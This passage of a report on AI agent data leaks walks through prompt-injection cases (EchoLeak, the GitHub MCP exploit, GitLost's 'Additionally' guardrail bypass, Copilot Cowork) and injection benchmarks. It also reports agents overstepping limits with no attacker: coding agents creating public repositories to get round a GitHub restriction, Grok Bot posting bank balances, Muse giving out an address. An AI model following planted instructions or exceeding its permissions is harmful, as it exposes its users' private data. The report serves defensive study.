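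Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and when the researchers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best method still worked 53.6% of the time in the email test, down from 99.8%, and 94.6% of the time in the calendar test, down from 100%. The training had included the email tools but not the calendar ones. Two other attack methods became much less successful in the calendar test, so some of the training carried over.

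Placing a warning after the outside text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information, helped more. The attack's success rate in the calendar test fell to 6.2%. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, such as their passport number when it fills in a booking. Shi and colleagues also found that models which follow instructions better can be easier to attack, and they reported a consensus among researchers that training alone cannot fully solve the problem. They tested the model by itself, whereas the public versions of Gemini had further safeguards.

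By 2026 the best models had become much better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Opus 5 in July as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models. A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

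Anthropic's results for agents that use a web browser were better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios when two extra safeguards were on. One scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5, higher than the 0.93% for Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model.

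Other developers' results vary widely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers figures that OpenAI published in August. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent was processing, which is how a malicious invitation arrives. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported the newest figures in December. They come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker and range from 2.3% for one of Google's Gemini 4 models to 94.3% for a model from Nvidia.

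| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts (July 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test (July 2026) | Claude Opus 5, with extra safeguards | 0% |
| | Claude Opus 5, without them | 3.7% |
| OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in content (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
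| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker (December 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

Only figures from the same test are comparable. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% on one test and 3.77% on another because the tests use different attacks and count attempts differently. Buyers have also had trouble comparing developers. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI published them for one, and Google published none for Gemini 3.

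Where and how an agent operates can matter as much as which model it uses. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

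Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which one strong attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Some targets apparently resist repeated attempts, while others fail quickly. An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit would therefore do better to spread attempts across many people than to repeat them on one.

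Calendar invitations suit that approach because, as Nassi and colleagues note, attacking more people only means sending more invitations. Suppose an attacker invites 100,000 people, and a tenth of them have an agent that reads the invitation and holds the necessary permissions. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% for a single attempt, the attack would work on about 20 people, and at 3.77% it would work on about 377. Real attackers might succeed less often than these tests, which use carefully developed attacks, and a provider that noticed thousands of similar invitations could block them. But even 20 successful attacks would be a serious incident if the victims included a hospital administrator or a company's lawyer.

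Gray Swan reports that 464 participants in a large public competition made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models in three weeks. NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI centre published the results with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user, as Miggo's did. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

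Choosing a resistant model and keeping its safeguards on is therefore worthwhile, and would probably stop most attackers who send a single invitation, but it doesn't reduce what a successful attacker gains. If an agent can search a whole mailbox and email strangers, the one attempt in 500 that works can still expose all of it. A more resistant model also wouldn't have prevented Ruth's leak, which involved no attacker.

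## Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub: outgoing channels that no one reviewed as such

In most of the calendar attacks, private data left through a tool that someone had knowingly given the agent, such as one for sending email, so an administrator who listed the agent's permissions would have found the tool. Such a list would have helped much less in two cases from 2025. Researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data by displaying an answer, and got an agent connected to GitHub to publish private data using a single access token that covered both private and public projects.

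### EchoLeak: how displaying an answer sends data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the email, files, internal sites and chats that the employee can open, and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Only people inside the organisation can use it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study named after the attack, notes that Copilot could not send email on its own. Although Copilot could read from many sources, a reviewer would have found no way for it to send data.

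The outgoing channel was the chat window. A model writes plain text with markup for headings, links and images, and the application turns this into a formatted answer. An image in that text is a web address, which can carry private data as the address in the Gemini calendar attack did. The application requests the image automatically when it displays the answer, so if the model writes an address that ends with a sentence from a confidential file, the server at that address receives the sentence. The address doesn't have to lead to a picture, and the user may see only a broken image.

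Aim Security, a startup, built an attack on this behaviour. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like office guidance but contains instructions that Copilot may follow.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
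3. Copilot follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the address of an image.
4. The employee's application displays the answer and requests the image, and the attacker's server records the address.

Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee must still ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on several common topics, such as staff leave.

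Microsoft had anticipated much of this and had three relevant safeguards in place:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming text | Catch instructions aimed at Copilot | The email addressed its human reader and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Take outside links and images out of answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing them |
| List of approved image sources | Stop the browser from contacting unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |

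Teams was a sensible entry on the approved list because Microsoft runs it, but one of its services would forward a request to any address. Approving Teams therefore allowed requests to reach any server on the internet.

Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data. He compares it to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach protected files, which is close to what happened with Hardy's compiler.

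### Five months to a fix

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to the same month. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He attributed the delay partly to the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them.

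Few details of the fix are public. Reddy and Gujral describe Microsoft stripping embedded images and the less common form of link from outside content, and they mention reports of new options to restrict Copilot's external communications.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both ratings describe how bad an attack could be, and there is no public evidence that one took place. Microsoft said it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers. Aim said only that it knew of no affected customers, and otherwise relied on Microsoft's assurance. Microsoft was probably in the best position to check, because the requests in the final version of the attack passed through its Teams service. A customer would have had a harder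 time, because the malicious email included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, and the employee's browser contacted only a Microsoft address.

Aim has given two different answers on whether companies could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If so, an administrator could have blocked the attack by making Copilot somewhat less useful. But they would first have needed a reason to suspect that incoming email could carry commands and that a displayed answer could send data out, and Copilot's permissions showed neither.

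Software companies had some warning, though. On the day of the disclosure, Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Aim claims EchoLeak was a first in a narrower sense, because earlier attacks required the user to point a chatbot at a malicious document, or could extract only limited data.

### Approved addresses that lead elsewhere

Researchers kept finding similar channels in other companies' products. Most of the examples below come from Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, and the GitHub Copilot Chat example comes from Dataconomy (2025).

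| Product | Reported | Outgoing channel | Why restrictions did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | An image in an answer | The approved list still contained an expired domain, which the researchers registered |
| Notion 3.0 | September 2025 | A web search | The search tool accepted whole web addresses as well as search terms |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | October 2025 | Images in an answer | GitHub's own image-forwarding service carried the data |
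| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | A file upload to Anthropic | Anthropic's address was on the approved list, and the attacker could have an account there too |

In three of these cases, the company had limited the agent to destinations it considered safe. Such a list still blocks the simplest attacks, but someone other than a destination's owner may be able to receive data through it, so each entry needs checking. GitHub took the blunter step of turning off images in Copilot Chat altogether, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*.

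In July 2026, an attack extracted private data from Claude through the links it opened. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web-reading tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so Claude could not add private data to the end of an address and open it. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. As Willison recounts, Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a pretext for Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. The order in which Claude opened the links revealed the name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

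Paul's attack makes it hard to classify any web-reading tool as read-only, because an agent's choice of which page to open reveals something to the website's owner. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, therefore limits outgoing web requests in general, but doesn't try to keep malicious instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. Willison praises it for using fixed rules that an attacker can't persuade a model to ignore, but OpenAI's head of security said it reduces functionality and is "not meant for everyone".

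### The GitHub connector: one token for public and private data

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. On a public repository, anyone on GitHub can open an issue, usually a bug report, and anyone can read a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. GitHub's official MCP connector lets an agent do all of this with an access token, which software presents instead of the user's password.

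Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025, demonstrates an attack. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the Zurich company, set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They opened an issue on the game, as any stranger could. In its text, which Willison quotes, they praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and proposed reading the introductory files in all the author's repositories to write something about them.

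The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request to the game's repository. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

The agent needed only one token, but the token allowed four quite different things:

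| | Public repository | Private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Takes in text from strangers | Takes in private data |
| Write | Publishes to anyone | Reaches only people with access |

The attack used every cell except the bottom right. Separate permissions for reading and writing would not have prevented it, because each would still have covered both public and private repositories. "Create a pull request" is a safe operation in a private repository that three colleagues can see, but in a public repository it publishes whatever the pull request contains. The operation has the same name in both cases, and only the repository specified in the call differs.

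A policy against risky pairs of permissions would also have missed the problem in the GitHub setup. Miggo's calendar attack involved two permissions, but the GitHub setup used only one credential, so a reviewer who counted credentials would have found no pair to flag.

The user could have stopped the leak at Claude Desktop's approval prompts for tool calls. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that developers could avoid the attack by checking those calls carefully, but Invariant Labs suspected that many choose "Always Allow" instead.

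Later evidence suggests that users often approve dangerous requests even when they see the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test that replaced one approval request partway through a session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid developers refused it. People may take more care with their own data than with a paid task, but a pull request on the user's own game looks much less alarming than a dangerous command.

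### One repository per session, and who was responsible

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Software between the agent and the connector compares each call with earlier ones and blocks any that names a different repository or owner, so the rule works even if the model is completely fooled. In the demonstration, Claude could still have read the malicious issue, but its first attempt to open a private repository would have failed.

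It also stops the agent from doing harmless work, such as comparing two public projects or updating a private program along with the private library it depends on. A narrower rule could block the agent from writing to public repositories only after it has read a private one, but the software would then have to track which repositories are private and what the agent has read.

Users can get a similar result by giving the agent a GitHub token that covers only selected repositories. A token for the game alone would have prevented the leak. But a developer who wants help with both the game and a private project has to keep two tokens and switch between them, because a single token covering both would allow the same leak.

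Almost nobody blamed GitHub's code. Invariant Labs called the problem architectural and said that GitHub could not solve it alone by changing its server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the attack used no bug in the connector, which could reach private data because it worked through the user's own account. Invariant Labs had an interest in this diagnosis because it sells the kind of software it recommended, but the diagnosis is sound. Like the calendar service in Ruth's case, the connector received valid requests and had no information about what had prompted them. GitHub could still help by encouraging users to choose tokens that give access to less data.

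Responsibility was much clearer with EchoLeak than in the GitHub case. Microsoft ran the assistant, the mailbox and the Teams service, so it could fix the whole chain without its customers doing anything. In the GitHub case, Anthropic supplied the model and the application, GitHub supplied the connector, and the user chose the token and the approval settings. Each could defend their own part, but none was responsible for checking how the parts worked together.

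### Copilot Cowork: a message to oneself

A May 2026 disclosure shows that the display problem persisted in Copilot Cowork, a newer Microsoft agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 account. Cowork can read files and send email and Teams messages. Microsoft's documentation says that it asks permission before sending either, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that messages to the user's own account went out without approval and that users had no setting to change this.

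The exception seems reasonable, since sending someone their own information reveals nothing to anyone else. But the messages could contain images from outside servers, and opening a message in Teams or Outlook sent a request to those servers. PromptArmor, a security company, combined this with download links that Cowork could create for the user's files. Anyone with a link could download the file without signing in.

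The researchers put five lines of malicious instructions in an 81-line skill, the kind users find online and install. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork collected download links for recent files and put them in the image addresses of a Teams message to the user. Opening the message sent the links to the attacker. The user could not have caught this by watching Cowork, because its activity display did not show the message's contents.

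The attack worked in all five trials, which are too few to estimate a precise success rate but enough to show that the result was not a fluke. When PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7 directly, it leaked more documents than Cowork's automatic choice of model because it searched more thoroughly for the week's files.

Microsoft had reviewed sending as a risk this time, so the gap was narrower than in EchoLeak. Microsoft's check depended on the recipient's name, and the data went to a server that was not on the recipient list. Administrators could block file downloads to limit the damage, but users could then not open the affected files in Word or Excel.

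In June 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. After a user clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link, an attacker could extract emails, calendar details and files through Copilot's search. Microsoft mitigated the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

### GitLost: a public comment with private contents

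The GitHub pattern appeared again in 2026, this time with no user present to approve the agent's actions. GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team describe a task in plain language, and an agent carries it out whenever a specified event occurs. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on such a workflow that Noma Security published in July. Noma's workflow started when an issue was assigned. The agent could read the issue and the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post a comment in reply.

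Noma's researchers opened an issue on a public repository, written as a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched an introductory file from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers found by trial and error that beginning a request with "Additionally" got around them.

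An attacker needed less luck than in 2025, because they didn't have to wait for a developer to ask about the issue.

GitHub's defenders have a stronger case here. GitHub's documentation says that a workflow can read other repositories only with a personal access token that covers them, so someone in the organisation has to create the dangerous combination of permissions. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured. Noma had suggested that GitHub add a warning about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that GitHub had not added one. A team that follows the documentation to give its agent useful context might not realise that it has also given strangers a way to request private files.

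Swiss IT Magazine's *GitLost* reports that Noma's advice includes restricting what an agent may post publicly, especially in reply to issues. This would restrict the outgoing channel while still letting an agent read several repositories.

All these attacks are researchers' demonstrations, but Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. Defences are also improving. According to Willison, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test coding agents in July, made 720 injection attempts against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's automatic approval mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation of this result.

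### PixelLeak: 13,000 screenshots in public

The largest leak of this kind needed no injection. In September 2026, Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, where coding agents had put them. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, attributes the leak to a gap in GitHub's features. Developers often ask an agent to attach screenshots to a pull request as proof that it has fixed a screen. GitHub accepts such images only through a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line. Some agents got around this by creating a public repository and putting the screenshots there.

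At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published billing records for a utility company this way. It created the repository in the developer's personal GitHub account, which the company's security team did not monitor. In 93% of the cases that Glow Labs found, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. A complete list of what each agent could do inside the company's GitHub organisation would not have covered these personal accounts.

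A one-repository rule could have caught the move from a private repository to a new public one, but only if it covered typed commands as well as connector calls. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour in Claude Code with Opus 5, one of the models that had withstood all the attacks in the Trajectory Labs test. The agent reasoned that it could not attach images from the private repository, so it made a public one for them.

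At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved this method as a skill within a week. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release.

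## Leaks without an attacker: a bank balance in Slack and inferences from routine tasks

The coding agents behind PixelLeak published company screenshots without anyone tricking them. Agents that manage people's personal affairs make similar mistakes. In autumn 2026, one such agent posted a chief executive's bank balances in his company's chat.

### A bank balance in the company Slack

Shane Mac co-founded and runs the startup XMTP Labs. Since August 2026 he had been using Grok Bot, a service from xAI that lets one person run several agents, or "bots". Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, which draws on an interview with Mac, describes two of his bots. "Personal CFO" had read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" had access to his work Slack. *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, from the Austrian newspaper Heute, adds that the finance bot was meant to send a monthly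 summary of his accounts only to him.

One summary went to the company's Slack instead. It showed Mac's checking and savings balances, the costs of building work on a house, and regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. He learned of it when an employee sent him a screenshot. According to Heute, the post appeared under Mac's name, and other executives could read it for about two hours.

The leak probably happened on 1 October. In *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026), published on Wednesday 7 October, Mac says it happened "last Thursday". That date would also suit a monthly summary. Five days earlier, xAI had announced that Grok Bot could connect to bank, card and investment accounts. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) reports that these connections are read-only and run through Plaid, a service that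 links apps to bank accounts, so Grok never receives the user's bank credentials.

Read-only access is a sensible precaution, and it ensured that the bot couldn't move Mac's money by mistake. But an agent that has read a balance can still repeat it anywhere the agent can write.

"I thought I had things set up as separate, personal and work," Mac told Mint. Anyone reviewing his bots' job descriptions would have found one bot that read bank accounts and another that posted in Slack, but none that did both.

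### Two possible routes into Slack

Published accounts explain the leak in different ways:

| Account | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Mac, in Mint | The agent confused chat groups with similar names after an ambiguous instruction |
| Heute | The finance bot had no access to Slack but could communicate with the bot that did, which chose the executives' channel because of the title "CFO" |
| Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* | The leak came after the agents shared one cloud computer |

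These explanations are partly compatible. Confusing two groups explains why the summary went to the wrong place. The other two concern how private banking data and access to Slack came together. Either the finance bot posted the summary itself, through a connection that Mac thought belonged to the other bot, or it passed the summary to the other bot, which posted it.

Grok Bot's design allows both. Cursor, a coding company that xAI's parent SpaceX has bought, runs the accounts behind Grok Bot. According to Cursor's guide, *Work with Grok Bot*, connected apps are "account-wide", so every bot a user runs can use them. If Mac had connected Slack this way, Personal CFO could have posted there directly.

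Bots can also hand work to each other, which xAI promoted as an advantage from the start. *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), published on 11 August, describes bots that message each other independently and share context without the user copying notes between chats. It says xAI's own staff often use a "chief of staff" bot above specialist bots for jobs such as expenses. Mac's setup looked much like the one xAI's staff use.

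Heute's claim that the finance bot had no access to Slack is hard to reconcile with apps being account-wide. The claim may describe how Mac believed he had set things up. He may also have linked Slack another way, because Cursor offers a Slack integration separate from the Slack app.

The shared computer may have mattered less than Ancell's account suggests. Cursor keeps the logins for connected apps off that computer, so a bot posting through the Slack app would not have needed it. The computer could still have contributed to the leak if one bot saved the summary as a file that the other opened, or if a browser on it was signed in to Slack.

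Only a record of the bots' tool calls and messages could show which route the summary took. When Mac asked the bot for an explanation, it replied, in part, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period." This reply is weak evidence, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of its behaviour without consulting that record.

Mac's own account also changed. In a post quoted by Heute, he said the scariest part was that nobody had prompted the bot to do this. In a later post, quoted by Mint, he wrote that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Both could be true if he had asked for a summary but not for a post in Slack. The later version deserves more weight because he'd had more time to find out what happened. Neither version involves an outsider planting instructions.

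### What changed in Grok Bot

The Grok Bot team told Mac that it had fixed the problem, according to Mint, which gives no details of the fix. Heute reports that Mac temporarily disabled all his personal connectors as a precaution.

The fix did not separate the bots. An undated early version of xAI's help page *Approvals, security, and privacy* states that all of a user's bots share files, browser sessions and command-line credentials, and warns, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." The version that xAI updated on 23 November 2026 gives the same explanation and warning.

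The November version describes a potentially useful addition to the cards a bot shows users when it needs approval for an action. Each card shows the proposed operation and its inputs, and some now carry a warning such as "This shares your data outside this chat". This warning directly addresses Mac's problem because it concerns where the data is going, not only which tool the bot wants to use. But nothing in the help page connects it to his case.

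The warning also works only if the card appears. A model-based feature called Auto Review checks each action and lets most run without asking. Users can add their own rules in plain language. One of xAI's examples is "Ask first before sending any external email," which would not have stopped a message posted in the company's own Slack. A rule against posting financial information anywhere would have been much better, but Mac would have had to think of it before the leak.

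Email has stricter controls. If a bot writes an email from its own address as part of work that the user did not start in chat, the email stays a draft until the user presses Send. This is a good safeguard for a monthly summary that runs in the background, but xAI describes it only for email, and a Slack post can reveal just as much.

Private data can remain exposed after a user deletes an agent or withdraws its access. Cursor warns that deleting a bot can leave its files and sign-ins on the shared computer, where the user's other bots can still use them. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says that users can withdraw an agent's access to an account, but there is "no taking back" data that it has already seen.

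### A home address on Facebook Marketplace

The same Los Angeles Times article describes a more frightening leak than Mac's. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger was standing outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed on a price and a pickup, given the buyer his address and, when the buyer arrived, written "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

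A seller who offers pickup has to tell the buyer where to come, so a rule against giving Robb's address to any stranger would have stopped the sale as well as the leak. Muse chose a plausible recipient, but Robb hadn't agreed to this buyer and this time. A filter that checked outgoing messages for addresses could have paused the conversation for his approval, which would have taken him very little effort.

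Even when a product asks for approval, its rule may depend on the wrong detail of an action. Annica Benning, who used an agent from the startup Instinct, told Mint that it normally sent her an approval link before it spent money on a credit card. But it bought a bikini without her approval because she had store credit and the purchase needed no card. No private data leaked, but the gap resembles the one in Copilot Cowork, which sent messages to the user's own account without approval. In both products, the agent could achieve the same effect through an action that didn't require approval.

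### Messages between agents

If Personal CFO did pass the summary to Chief of Staff, Mac's data moved twice, first between the two agents and then into Slack. His colleagues could see only the second move. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured in *AgentLeak* how much private data moves between agents out of sight. They had noticed the problem in healthcare systems, where a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent while producing a harmless appointment confirmation.

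Their benchmark contains 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a "vault" of private fields and a list of the fields the task needs. For example, an agent that books an appointment needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. A coordinating agent divides the task among worker agents, and the researchers record the agents' messages to each other, the data they store and their final output.

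A leak occurs when a field the task does not need appears in one of these places. To find leaks, the researchers searched for planted marker strings, extracted structured fields such as identification numbers, and had a language model judge the text. They tested five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B) and obtained 4,979 valid runs.

| Where unnecessary private data appeared | Share of runs |
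|---|---|
| Final output, one agent working alone | 43.2% |
| Final output, several agents | 27.2% |
| Memory shared by the agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these three places, several agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among several agents made the final output safer, but almost every run that leaked did so in the messages between agents. A check of only the final output would have found leaks in 27.2% of runs and missed them in another 41.7%. It would therefore have missed about 61% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues understate this finding when they describe it as missing 41.7% of violations, because that figure is a share of all runs.

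The standard is strict, however, because an agent that tells another agent too much counts as leaking even if no person ever reads the message. The researchers argue that such messages end up in logs and storage, where an attacker or an infrastructure provider might reach them, and that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to limit internal sharing too. That is a reasonable basis for a compliance test, but it does not mean that outsiders learned something private in 68.9% of runs. The researchers themselves consider only the final output a fair basis for comparing one agent with several.

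The figures also may not fully apply to a question like Mac's. The benchmark's threat model ranges from ordinary use to attackers who control part of the system, so its averages may not describe attack-free use alone. The tested models date from 2024, and newer ones may share less.

The experiment still points to a practical defence in limiting what agents tell each other. An agent that posts in Slack can leak only what has reached it. If Chief of Staff had received only a note that the monthly summary was ready, it would have had no balances to post. El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed five popular toolkits for building such systems and found hardly any protection for messages between agents. In one of them, MetaGPT, every agent can see every message.

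### A job search in an expense report

Mac's balances were in his bank accounts, and the Leeds closure was in an email to Ruth. In both cases the agent repeated what a single source stated outright. An agent can also reveal information that none of its sources states.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, illustrate this with a constructed example. A user asks an assistant to process a weekly expense report, which will go to the user's manager. The assistant consults four tools:

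- The bank statement shows a charge at a restaurant.
- The calendar has an entry for a lunch that matches the charge.
- The contacts list Jason M. as a recruiter at a competitor.
- The search history includes "non-compete validity", a query about whether an employer can stop former staff from joining a rival.

The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for a job with the competitor, and says so in the report. The manager doesn't need to know this, and the user didn't ask the assistant to infer it.

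Qiao and colleagues define such a leak by three conditions. In their notation, I is the user's request, O is the set of tool results and S is the conclusion. The symbol ⊢ means "supports", and ⊬ means "does not support".

| Condition | Formal statement | In the expense report |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is sensitive | S belongs to a defined set of sensitive conclusions | The user is looking for another job |
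| No single result supports it | (I, {oᵢ}) ⊬ S for every result oᵢ in O | A restaurant charge or a legal query has many innocent explanations |
| A combination of results supports it | (I, M) ⊢ S for some subset M of O with at least two results | The charge, the lunch, the recruiter and the query all point the same way |

"Supports" here means that a set procedure, in which a judge assesses the evidence and an audit follows, gives high confidence in the conclusion. The conclusion could still be wrong. The user might be helping a friend with a contract, or Jason M. might be a cousin. A false report of a job search could damage someone's standing with their manager as badly as a true one.

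Because of the second condition, reviewing permissions separately can't catch the problem. A reviewer could read every result from every tool, not just the scope names, and still find nothing sensitive in any one of them.

### The mosaic effect

Intelligence agencies have long worried about the same problem, which they call the "mosaic effect". Someone who collects enough unclassified pieces of information may be able to reconstruct a classified fact. Qiao and colleagues also compare the problem to attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data by linking separate datasets that each look harmless.

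An agent makes linking records much easier. This used to require someone with a reason, the skill and the time. An assistant that prepares an expense report already has the records open and combines them as part of the job. It can also follow up on what it finds, since each result can influence which tool it calls next.

The effect is hard to prevent by protecting individual facts. An agency that classified every fact that might help reveal a secret would have to classify almost everything. Similarly, a user who hid every possible clue from an assistant would have to hide their calendar, contacts and bank statement, which would make the assistant useless to them. How much a fact reveals also depends on what else is known. For example, the lunch with Jason M. reveals little to someone who does not know his profession.

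Researchers have paid relatively little attention to leaks of this kind. Qiao and colleagues cite a review of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, in which 92% of the relevant work was about either models memorising their training data or people disclosing information directly in a chat.

### How often models state the conclusion

To measure the risk, Qiao and colleagues built a benchmark called TOP-Bench. An early version had 180 scenarios, and the current one has 1,000. Each task is synthetic, and the researchers construct it backwards:

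1. They choose a sensitive conclusion, such as a health condition or a financial problem.
2. They break it into two, three, four or five clues, each too weak to support the conclusion alone.
3. They put each clue into the result of a different tool, together with information that the task needs.
4. They add irrelevant tools until there are six.
5. They write an ordinary request that requires all the tools containing clues but does not ask for the conclusion.

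Two language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, help write the tasks, which are then validated. Equal numbers of tasks have two, three, four and five clues.

The third step makes the benchmark's leaks harder to prevent than the expense report's. An expense report doesn't obviously require the user's search history, so least privilege would remove that clue without hindering the task. In TOP-Bench, every tool that supplies a clue also supplies something the task needs, so removing the tool would leave the task unfinished.

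In the test, a model sees the request and the descriptions of the six tools, then chooses which to use. It receives stored results from those tools and writes its answer. The six models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and two sizes of Qwen3. On average, they completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%.

The researchers combine the two results into a single "H-score". A leakage rate of 88.6% means that the models kept the conclusion private in 11.4% of tasks, and the H-score is the harmonic mean of that figure and the completion rate:

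2 × 98.0 × 11.4 ÷ (98.0 + 11.4) = 20.4

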